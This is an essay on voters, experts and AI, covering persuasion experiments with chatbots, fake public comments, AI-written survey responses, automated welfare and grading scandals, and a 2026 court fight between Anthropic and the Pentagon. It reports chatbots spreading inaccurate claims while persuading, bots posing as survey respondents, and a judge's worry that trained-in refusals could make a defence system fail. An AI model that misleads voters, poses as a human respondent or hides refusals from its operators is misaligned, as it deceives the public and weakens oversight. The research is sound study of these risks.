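The Moral Machine, an online survey by Edmond Awad and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked people which of two groups a driverless car should kill if its brakes failed. By 2018, when the researchers published the results, they had collected almost 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories. People strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

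Germany already had an ethics code for self-driving cars that differed from public opinion on age. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) was written by fourteen people appointed by the transport minister, including a former constitutional judge, a bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. They agreed with the public that cars should put human life above animals and property, and accepted that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. But they strictly prohibited choosing between victims by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. The government adopted a plan to put the code into effect in August 2017, according to *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, by the law firm Bird & Bird. In 2021, the German parliament passed a law that forbids self-driving systems from weighing lives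 by personal characteristics.

The law should bind the car, even if the fourteen appointees knew no better than millions of people. The Moral Machine was a survey of volunteers, many of them young men, rather than a vote. It also made them pick a victim and had no option for treating everyone equally. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in a 2020 study, most people chose it. The public and the code therefore disagreed partly because of how the question was asked.

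There is still a respectable case for counting age. Everyone who is old was once young, so a rule that favours the young could treat people equally over a lifetime, which a rule favouring men or white people could not. A legislature might accept that argument for self-driving cars, as it might for allocating donor livers. It would then have to decide whose opinion to follow, since the preference for the young was weaker in many Asian countries than elsewhere. It would also have to ask whether cars could apply the rule. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving noted that no existing car had the information to compare the harm from different crashes reliably, let alone guess the ages of the people involved.

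### Would voters have banned the electric light?

Townhall's column on AI gives a reason for keeping voters out of decisions about new technology: "Fear tends to outweigh everything else". Nuclear power is the obvious test, because many people fear it even though it has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal.

Austria had finished building a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, when it held a referendum on 5 November 1978. The plant lost by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, or about 30,000 votes, and has never run. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, supported it and had hinted that he might resign if it lost, so some people probably voted against him and not the reactor. (He stayed, and won a larger majority the next year.)

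A plant of Zwentendorf's size, about 700 megawatts, would produce roughly 4.9 terawatt-hours a year if it ran 80 per cent of the time. In 2007, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution. If coal had replaced all of Zwentendorf's electricity, the vote would have led to about 120 deaths a year. Austria gets most of its electricity from hydropower, so the true figure is probably much lower, but the country did build a coal plant nearby.

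The German case is better documented. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors within months, and it closed the last three in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared the country's power generation with an estimate of what it would have been if the reactors had kept running. Coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In a 2019 draft, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In the final version, from 2022, they put the total cost at €3–8 billion a year, most of it from these deaths, and concluded that only someone who greatly overestimated the danger of nuclear accidents could think the policy worthwhile. Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato calculated in 2019 that Germany and Japan could together have prevented about 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting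 coal and gas instead of nuclear power.

Angela Merkel's government made the decision that caused those deaths, and parliament approved it by a large majority, without a referendum. Elected representatives, the filter that Townhall recommends, didn't stop it. Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only the year before. She was probably responding to public fear when she reversed course, which means representatives can pass on voters' mistakes as well as correct them.

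Voters don't always reject technology. Two thirds of Swiss voters rejected broad restrictions on genetic engineering in 1998, and 54 per cent refused in 2016 to close their nuclear plants early. In 2004, Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research, which the federal government was then restricting. We can't calculate an error rate from these examples, but they show that a society can vote on technology without halting technological progress.

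The nuclear cases are still a fair warning about AI. People find it easier to imagine a reactor exploding than a thousand deaths from dirty air, and they may likewise overlook patients who die because a useful medical AI was banned. But a parliament can later repeal a mistaken ban, while nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Voters who are unsure therefore have some reason to favor a ban.

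### What the safeguards cost

Democracies have several ways to restrain a mistaken majority without taking away anyone's vote, but they all leave voters with less control.

Constitutional rights put some decisions beyond an ordinary majority, but their quality depends on the people who write and interpret them. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not ban slavery from federal territories, partly because slaveholders had a right to their property. Rights can also be hard to change. German voters can't remove the protection of human dignity from their constitution by any majority. This protects dignity from a hostile majority, but it also makes it hard for voters to override a court that interprets the principle in a way most of them reject. In 2006, Germany's constitutional court used the principle to strike down a law that let the air force shoot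 down a hijacked airliner.

Courts can protect people who lack the votes to protect themselves, as the Swiss rulings did. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that judges disagree about rights just as citizens do, and then settle the matter by majority vote themselves. In a five-to-four ruling, one judge's vote can outweigh those of several million citizens. Courts also don't always resist a frightened government. In 1944, the US Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, which an elected president had ordered and Congress had backed.

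Supermajority requirements protect whoever benefits from the existing rules. That is sometimes a vulnerable minority, but in the American South it was often the people oppressing one. The House of Representatives passed a bill against lynching in 1922, and southern senators blocked it with a filibuster.

Requiring reasons takes away less control than any of these, since the Swiss councils could still reject people. But a prejudiced councillor can learn to write "insufficient language skills", and appeals take time and money that some applicants don't have. The requirement also doesn't work for a mass vote, because voters who had to defend their choices in public would lose the protection that secret ballots give them from bullying employers and neighbours.

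Representation makes this kind of explanation possible, because a few named people make the decision and must answer for it. But voters then depend on politicians who may listen more closely to their party or their donors. For AI, a legislature could set the general rule and have a licensing authority apply it and publish its reasons, which a court could review. If the authority refused to license a model, the court could overturn the refusal if it was based on a factual error or on prejudice against the company. The court should not overturn it just because the judges would have accepted more risk, since that choice belongs to the public.

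## When majorities are manipulated

Voters make mistakes on their own, but sometimes another party tries to cause those mistakes. A company that needs public approval to release a powerful AI model could change what voters believe, for example by playing down a failed safety test. It could also distort who is counted by filling the consultation with invented supporters, or write the question so that every available answer suits it. Each method needs a different defence. An identity check can catch invented supporters, for example, but it doesn't correct false beliefs among real voters.

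### What a chatbot can do to an opinion

Persuasion isn't always manipulation. A voter who changes her mind because a chatbot told her something true and relevant is better prepared to vote. The danger is that AI also seems to persuade people well with false claims.

The largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 91,000 conversations in which British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Each model was told to persuade the person of a particular position. On average, opinions moved 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

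The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction to be "as persuasive as you can". Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, so the fear that campaigns will use personal data to exploit each voter's weaknesses looks exaggerated so far. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring. They found no clear benefit from conversation either, whereas in the British experiments, conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message.

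About 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by about 16 points, and nearly 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate. The inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model short of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws". A campaign could therefore mislead voters unintentionally by training its chatbot to be as persuasive as possible.

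Rand also worked on a 2025 study in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points, and that about a third of the effect remained after a month. By their estimate, political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The effects were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, and largest among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. People probably had weaker opinions about psychedelics than about Trump. If so, a vote on a technical AI rule would be easier to influence than a presidential election.

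The chatbots were supposed to stick to the facts, but those backing right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country. Two campaigns that give the same model equally honest instructions could therefore mislead voters to different degrees.

### World champions against a machine

Human campaigners also persuade people and get facts wrong, so it matters whether AI is more persuasive than they are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, fundraisers who had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The best of these persuaders could win £1,000.

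| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

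Listeners' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of those claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This undermines the hope that voters will learn to ignore a dishonest chatbot, so someone else has to check what it tells them.

### From a paid survey to a polling station

None of these three studies recorded how anyone voted. Rand said roughly one in ten Canadian and Polish participants, and about one in 25 Americans, switched their voting intention, but he warned in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that intentions aren't votes. The participants in the comparison with human experts were also paid volunteers who typically stayed for 14 minutes, longer than many voters would.

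There is some evidence that AI can change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied actions such as signing petitions. In a comparison of AI with professional canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

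The changes in opinion lasted a little better. When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable.

Field experiments on ordinary campaigning give further reason for caution. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 of them and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. Contacting people months ahead often changed their minds, but the effect usually faded before election day. AI conversations may work better than leaflets and phone calls, but researchers would need a field experiment to show this. They could, for example, offer the conversations in randomly chosen districts and compare official results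 there with results elsewhere.

How many people a chatbot reaches matters as much as how persuasive it is. Austria's vote against the Zwentendorf reactor was decided by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, so 15,000 people changing sides would have reversed it. If one person in 25 switched after a conversation, a campaign would have needed 375,000 conversations. If only a third of those switches lasted until polling day, it would have needed to talk to more than 1.1 million people, about a third of everyone who voted. A campaign's own chatbot is unlikely to attract that many voters. A general-purpose assistant might, because hundreds of millions of people already use one every week.

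### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked the public about repealing "net neutrality", the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster speeds (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, 2021). The FCC received more than 22 million comments. In 2021, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

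Contractors for the broadband industry produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, all in favour of repealing net neutrality, for a little over $4 million, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). That is about 50 cents each. The industry's campaign also sent more than half a million fake letters to Congress. According to an internal planning document quoted by Threatpost, the appearance of grassroots opposition would give the FCC "cover". HuffPost reports that one 19-year-old student sent 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names, whereas the industry's contractors used real people's names without their consent.

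Three contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million, but James found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew about the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Law&Crime reports that she also did not find that the companies had broken New York law. A company can apparently escape punishment if it pays someone else to find supporters and doesn't ask how they do it.

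The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome, because the FCC's chairman already favoured repeal and the agency doesn't have to follow the majority of comments. But the fakes outnumbered some four million genuine comments, so nobody could tell from the totals what the public wanted. If the consultation had been binding, the comments submitted by a student and a few contractors would have outweighed everyone else's.

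People can now use AI to fake a thoughtful participant, not just a name on a form letter. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI system that completes surveys by itself. In his abstract, which appears in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he writes that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response".

That shows what is possible but not how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey's checks is much easier than remaining on a panel that tracks its members' identities and behaviour over time. A later study found likely AI answers in fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but in 16 per cent of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Retraction Watch's *Are AI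 chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, paid for that study and built its detector, which outsiders can't test. Prolific also employs one of Westwood's critics, and another used to advise it, so these reassurances need independent confirmation.

Suppose the genuine responses to a consultation are evenly divided and all the fake ones favour the same side. If 1 per cent of responses are fake, that side gets 50.5 per cent of the total. If 16 per cent are fake, it gets 58 per cent, which looks like a clear mandate.

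The suspected bots in the Prolific study gave poor-quality answers, so they were probably old-fashioned scripts. When the researchers ran current chatbots through the same survey, the chatbots outperformed people on nearly every measure of quality. An organiser who filters out careless answers could therefore remove real people's responses and keep those from chatbots.

### Who writes the question

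A company can also steer a consultation through the wording of its questions, even when every participant is real and well informed. In 1941, the pollster Donald Rugg reported that 62 per cent of Americans said the country should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent said it should "forbid" them. The two answers have the same practical effect. A developer that wants permission to release a model could therefore get a more favourable result by asking whether the release should be forbidden than by asking whether it should be allowed.

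Leaving a drawback out of a poll question can also create a majority. In January 2003, the Pew Research Center found that 68 per cent of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq. When Pew added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support fell to 43 per cent. Similarly, most people will agree that an AI assistant should remember their preferences. Fewer may agree if they are told that the company will keep their conversations for years.

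Control over which options people vote on can matter more than how the question is worded. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much someone gains by making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose an assistant currently deletes every conversation immediately. The typical user would like it to keep conversations for 30 days and dislikes a longer period as much as an equally shorter one. The company wants to keep them as long as possible. If it makes users choose between 59 days and immediate deletion, the typical user votes for 59, because 59 is slightly closer to 30 than zero is. The company gets almost twice the period the typical user wanted and can truthfully announce that a majority approved it. If users could propose amendments, 30 days would win.

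The result of a vote depends heavily on the fallback, which is the arrangement that stays in place if the proposal fails. A company that can make the current arrangement worse before the vote, say by removing a popular feature, can get approval for a less popular proposal than it otherwise could. It can also choose when to consult people, and a consultation on whether to build a data centre is of little use after the foundations are laid. At the lower levels of the scale that Ovadya and colleagues propose, the company keeps control of both the question and the timing.

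An independent body can take over some of this power. Before Scotland's independence referendum in 2014, the Scottish government wanted to ask, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Electoral Commission tested the wording, found that "Do you agree" could encourage people to say yes, and had it removed. A similar body could write the questions for consultations on AI and let participants add options.

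### Defences and their limits

Identity checks would have stopped the student's invented commenters and made it harder for the broadband contractors to use other people's names. But *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* says that most current research platforms do little to verify that participants are human. Even strict checks can't show who wrote an answer. In a pilot study on Prolific, which checks its members' identity documents, 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, according to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. Some may have had innocent reasons. Checks also exclude people without documents and discourage those who fear their employer will learn what they said.

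Choosing participants by lot is a better defence against flooding. If organisers draw 100 names from the electoral roll, eight million fake comments have no effect on who is chosen. But people can refuse to take part. If supporters of an AI ban are twice as likely as opponents to accept the invitation, an evenly divided public will produce an assembly that is two thirds in favour. Balancing the group by age, sex and region won't correct this, so organisers should also ask people's opinions on the subject and balance those. Lobbyists can target 100 people more easily than a million, which is a reason to keep members' names private until they have decided. Random selection also doesn't correct for misinformation. If the public has been misled, people drawn at random from it will have been misled too.

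Audits are good at finding fake people. If one comment in ten is fake, an auditor who contacts 50 randomly chosen commenters has a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one fake. The FCC could have discovered the fake comments it received in a week. But BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign* says the outlet's journalists investigated the comments in 2019, and the Attorney General's report came two years later, long after the repeal had taken effect. Auditors can also check the claims of a chatbot that is trying to change voters' beliefs, though they can't do much about the beliefs themselves.

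Telling people that they are talking to an AI is worth doing but unlikely to be enough. The AI in the *Nature* experiments persuaded participants even though, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, they knew it would try to.

Delaying a decision allows time for audits and for the effects of a persuasive conversation to wear off. In Nevada, voters must approve a citizens' amendment to the state constitution at two elections, two years apart. About 53 per cent backed open primaries and ranked-choice voting in 2022, but about 53 per cent rejected them in 2024. The reversal shows that one vote can be a poor guide to settled opinion, though it isn't evidence that anyone manipulated the first vote. A well-funded campaign can keep talking to voters throughout the delay, however, and nobody knows whether repeated AI conversations have lasting effects. Delay also favours the status quo. If an unsafe model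 is on the market, waiting two years to confirm a ban would be a serious mistake, so a temporary restriction should apply in the meantime.

### Is one decider easier to corrupt than a million?

The public's vulnerability to manipulation doesn't by itself justify giving the decision to a ruler, a panel of experts or an AI. They can be manipulated too, and a manipulator with a single target can concentrate all their resources on it.

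Suppose a briber has a one-in-five chance of winning over any given person, and everyone he fails to win over votes against him. He wins over a single ruler 20 per cent of the time. He wins a majority on a panel of nine about 2 per cent of the time, and on a panel of 101 practically never. A panel gives less protection if its honest members disagree, because when eight members are split four to four, he needs to win over only the ninth.

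The secret ballot also protects large electorates, because a briber can't check how people voted, whereas a minister's decision is public and he can see whether she did what he paid for. Until 1958, Chilean landowners could see how their workers voted. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found in 2008 that places where landowners had the most control over their workers had voted much more heavily for right-wing parties, and that this difference disappeared once ballots were secret.

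Small groups also have advantages. Nine experts can publish their finances and explain their reasoning, which a million voters can't. Experts should also be harder to fool about their own subject, since the *Nature* study found that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. But expertise doesn't help much against false information from a trusted source. China's leaders misjudged the famine partly because they couldn't check what their officials reported.

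Having many voters stops protecting against manipulation when they all depend on the same source, just as correlated errors undermine the jury theorem. Instead of bribing half a million voters, someone can bribe the television station they all watch. Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief in the 1990s, did this and kept records. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido studied them in 2004 and found that he typically paid the owner of a television channel about a hundred times as much as a politician, and paid judges even less than politicians. He evidently thought television was the most dangerous check on the government. In September 2000, Canal N, a small cable channel he hadn't bribed, broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and the government collapsed within weeks.

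A popular chatbot could become a source of this kind. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI developers can favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access to the best AI. Developers may also change a model's influence by accident. In the 2025 experiments, a newer version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than an older one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. Both versions were called GPT-4o, so an ordinary user might not have noticed the change.

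If an AI made the decisions itself, whoever controlled its training or instructions could affect every decision at once, and a trick that fooled one copy would probably fool the others. It would have one advantage over a minister, because an auditor could give it the same case a thousand times, changing only the name of the company that stands to benefit. That works only if the auditor tests the version in use.

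A public vote on AI rules would be especially exposed to manipulation, because many voters would ask a chatbot about it, and the chatbot's developer would have an interest in the result. Electoral authorities could have independent testers ask all the popular chatbots the same questions about the ballot every day of the campaign and publish the answers. Voters could then see where the chatbots disagree, and journalists would know which claims to check.

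## Automated decisions by governments: who caught the errors

Elected governments have handed high-stakes decisions to software, and some of the results were disastrous. Official inquiries have examined three cases, in Australia, the Netherlands and England. None of the systems resembled a modern chatbot, and the Australian one did little more than divide people's annual income by 26. But the people they harmed couldn't opt out, so the cases show how long an automated mistake can last.

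### Robodebt: dividing by 26

Robodebt was a scheme to recover supposed overpayments made to Australians on welfare since the 2010–11 financial year. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, the Department of Human Services developed the proposal. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, put it forward as a budget measure in 2015.

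Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office usually supplied only a total for the year. The software divided that total by 26 and assumed the person had earned the same amount every fortnight. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, the software calculated a debt from the difference.

Suppose a woman is out of work and on benefits for 13 fortnights. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing for the rest of the year. She earns $26,000 for the year, or $1,000 a fortnight on average. In this simplified example, the benefit is $560 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

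| While she was on benefits | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $560 | $110 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,280 | $1,430 |

She reported her income honestly and received the right amount, but the scheme would calculate that she owed $5,850. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Officials had compared tax and welfare records for years, but had generally treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips from jobs they had left years before.

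Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, warned about averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averages would need a change in the law. The commission found that Morrison allowed the cabinet to be misled about this, which he denies.

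The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. A Senate committee recommended suspending it in 2017. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling applied only to the case at hand and usually went unpublished, so the department could cancel one person's debt and keep sending the same letter to everyone else. The official watchdogs didn't stop the scheme either. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) notes that the final report was damning about both the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

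The government had seized Deanna Amato's tax refund to pay a debt she didn't owe, and she took a test case to the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. In November 2019, shortly before the court was due to hear it, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averages. It then conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful.

By then the scheme had run for nearly four and a half years and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government had to refund what it had collected, and in 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further $475 million. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

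### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch affair lasted even longer. The tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and reclaims any excess. From the mid-2000s, it often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or a shortfall in the parents' own contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013, an algorithm trained on earlier files gave each application a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials were not told why the system had selected a particular family. They were therefore checking the system's work without any way to tell whether it was wrong.

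The algorithm only chose whom to investigate. The consequences were ruinous because officials and judges read the law as requiring full repayment. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and compensating them has cost billions of euros.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran a childcare agency, noticed in 2014 that many of the agency's clients had lost their benefits at the same time. The National Ombudsman took up their case in 2017. That year, a legal adviser at the tax authority wrote that the authority had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her memo didn't reach parliament until 2020. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL spent years uncovering the facts. Meanwhile, the country's highest administrative court kept upholding full repayment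 until October 2019.

A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. It blamed ministers and officials, but also parliament for passing such a harsh law and the courts for enforcing it so rigidly. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the following month. His party won the election two months later, and he remained prime minister.

### Four days in August

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of COVID-19. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep grades roughly in line with those of earlier years. Teachers sent in a predicted grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject.

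For larger classes, Ofqual's algorithm used teachers' rankings but not their predicted grades. It calculated how many of each grade a school should receive from the school's results over the previous three years and this year's students' earlier exam results, then assigned those grades in rank order. If the calculation gave a history class of 20 students two As, eight Bs and ten Cs, the third-ranked student got a B, however good her essays were. A brilliant student at a school with poor results could lose a university place because of earlier students' grades. Very small classes kept their teachers' more generous predictions, which favoured private schools because they have more such classes.

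Students received their A-level results on 13 August, and nearly 40 per cent of the grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Students protested outside the Department for Education, lawyers prepared a court challenge, and members of parliament heard from angry parents. On 17 August, Williamson and Ofqual agreed to give students the teachers' grade wherever it was higher.

The correction also caused problems. The share of A-level entries awarded one of the top two grades rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent, and popular universities had more qualified students than places. The Office for Statistics Regulation concluded in its 2021 review that it would have been extremely difficult to win public confidence in any statistical model for this task. Ministers could have learned this earlier, because a parliamentary committee had raised concerns about fairness in July and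 Scotland had abandoned a similar system two days before the English results came out.

### Which institutions did the correcting?

All three governments were elected and followed more or less ordinary procedures. Robodebt was in the budget, and Morrison had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", which probably appealed to many voters who weren't on welfare. An electoral mandate to set up an automated system doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice when it harms people.

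| | Robodebt | Dutch benefits | English grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Government re-elected in 2016 and 2019; its successor held the inquiry | Prime minister's party won again after the scandal | None took place before the reversal |
| Courts | Tribunals had little effect; a Federal Court case ended the practice | Upheld full repayment until 2019 | A threatened case added pressure |
| Press and public | Criticism from 2016 didn't stop it | Journalists helped uncover it | Protests forced a reversal |
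| Legislature | Senate committee's advice ignored in 2017 | Two members exposed it; a committee held hearings | Committee warned in July; members demanded a change |

Elections stopped none of the schemes, but one helped with accountability in Australia. The new government elected in 2022 had made a Royal Commission a key election commitment, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Courts, journalists and legislators did more to correct the errors, though each also failed for years in at least one country.

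The victims' circumstances explain much of the difference in speed. English students all received their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. They also had a deadline, because universities were filling places that week. An Australian who received a debt letter had no easy way to find out that thousands of other letters were wrong, and many people assumed the mistake was their own. Democracies seem to neglect such scattered harm for the same reason India tolerated chronic hunger after it learned to prevent famines.

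Appeals need to do more than fix one person's case. If a tribunal finds a fault in the agency's method, the agency should have to suspend it or defend it in a higher court within a few weeks. Under this rule, the first few successful appeals could have ended Robodebt in 2017.

Counting known scandals makes the governments that are best at hiding failures look better than they are, so these scandals do not show that democracies automate badly and autocracies do it well. Failures in autocracies do sometimes come to light. Much of what outsiders know about automated policing in Xinjiang, in western China, comes from leaked documents that foreign journalists published in 2019. According to one document, a surveillance platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious in a single week in June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. No Chinese court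 or parliamentary committee has publicly examined how many of those people the system had wrongly flagged.

### When a supplier says no

In these three cases, officials misused systems they controlled. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was about whether the company that supplies an AI system may limit how an elected government uses it.

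American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the company's terms allowed the military to use Claude for purposes including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department demanded a contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to wage war autonomously, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

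Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both essential and a danger to national security.

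Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave some six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He said the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". A formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Anthropic more contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

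### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts later reached opposite conclusions.

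| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the law at issue? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic's restrictions qualify? | No, they were not sabotage or subversion | Yes, training a model to refuse tasks counts as "manipulating" it |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term |
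| Result | Overturned the wider government ban and the boycott by contractors | Upheld Claude's exclusion from Pentagon systems and defence contract work |

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) sets out the difference between the two laws, which explains part of the disagreement. The judges also saw the danger differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic couldn't see, change or shut down a model once the military was running it. In Washington, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model beforehand, so that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Both points can be true, because a company that has no control over a delivered model may still have built in refusals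 that nobody discovers until a battle. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but no test covers every situation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought Congress passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and did not mean it for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

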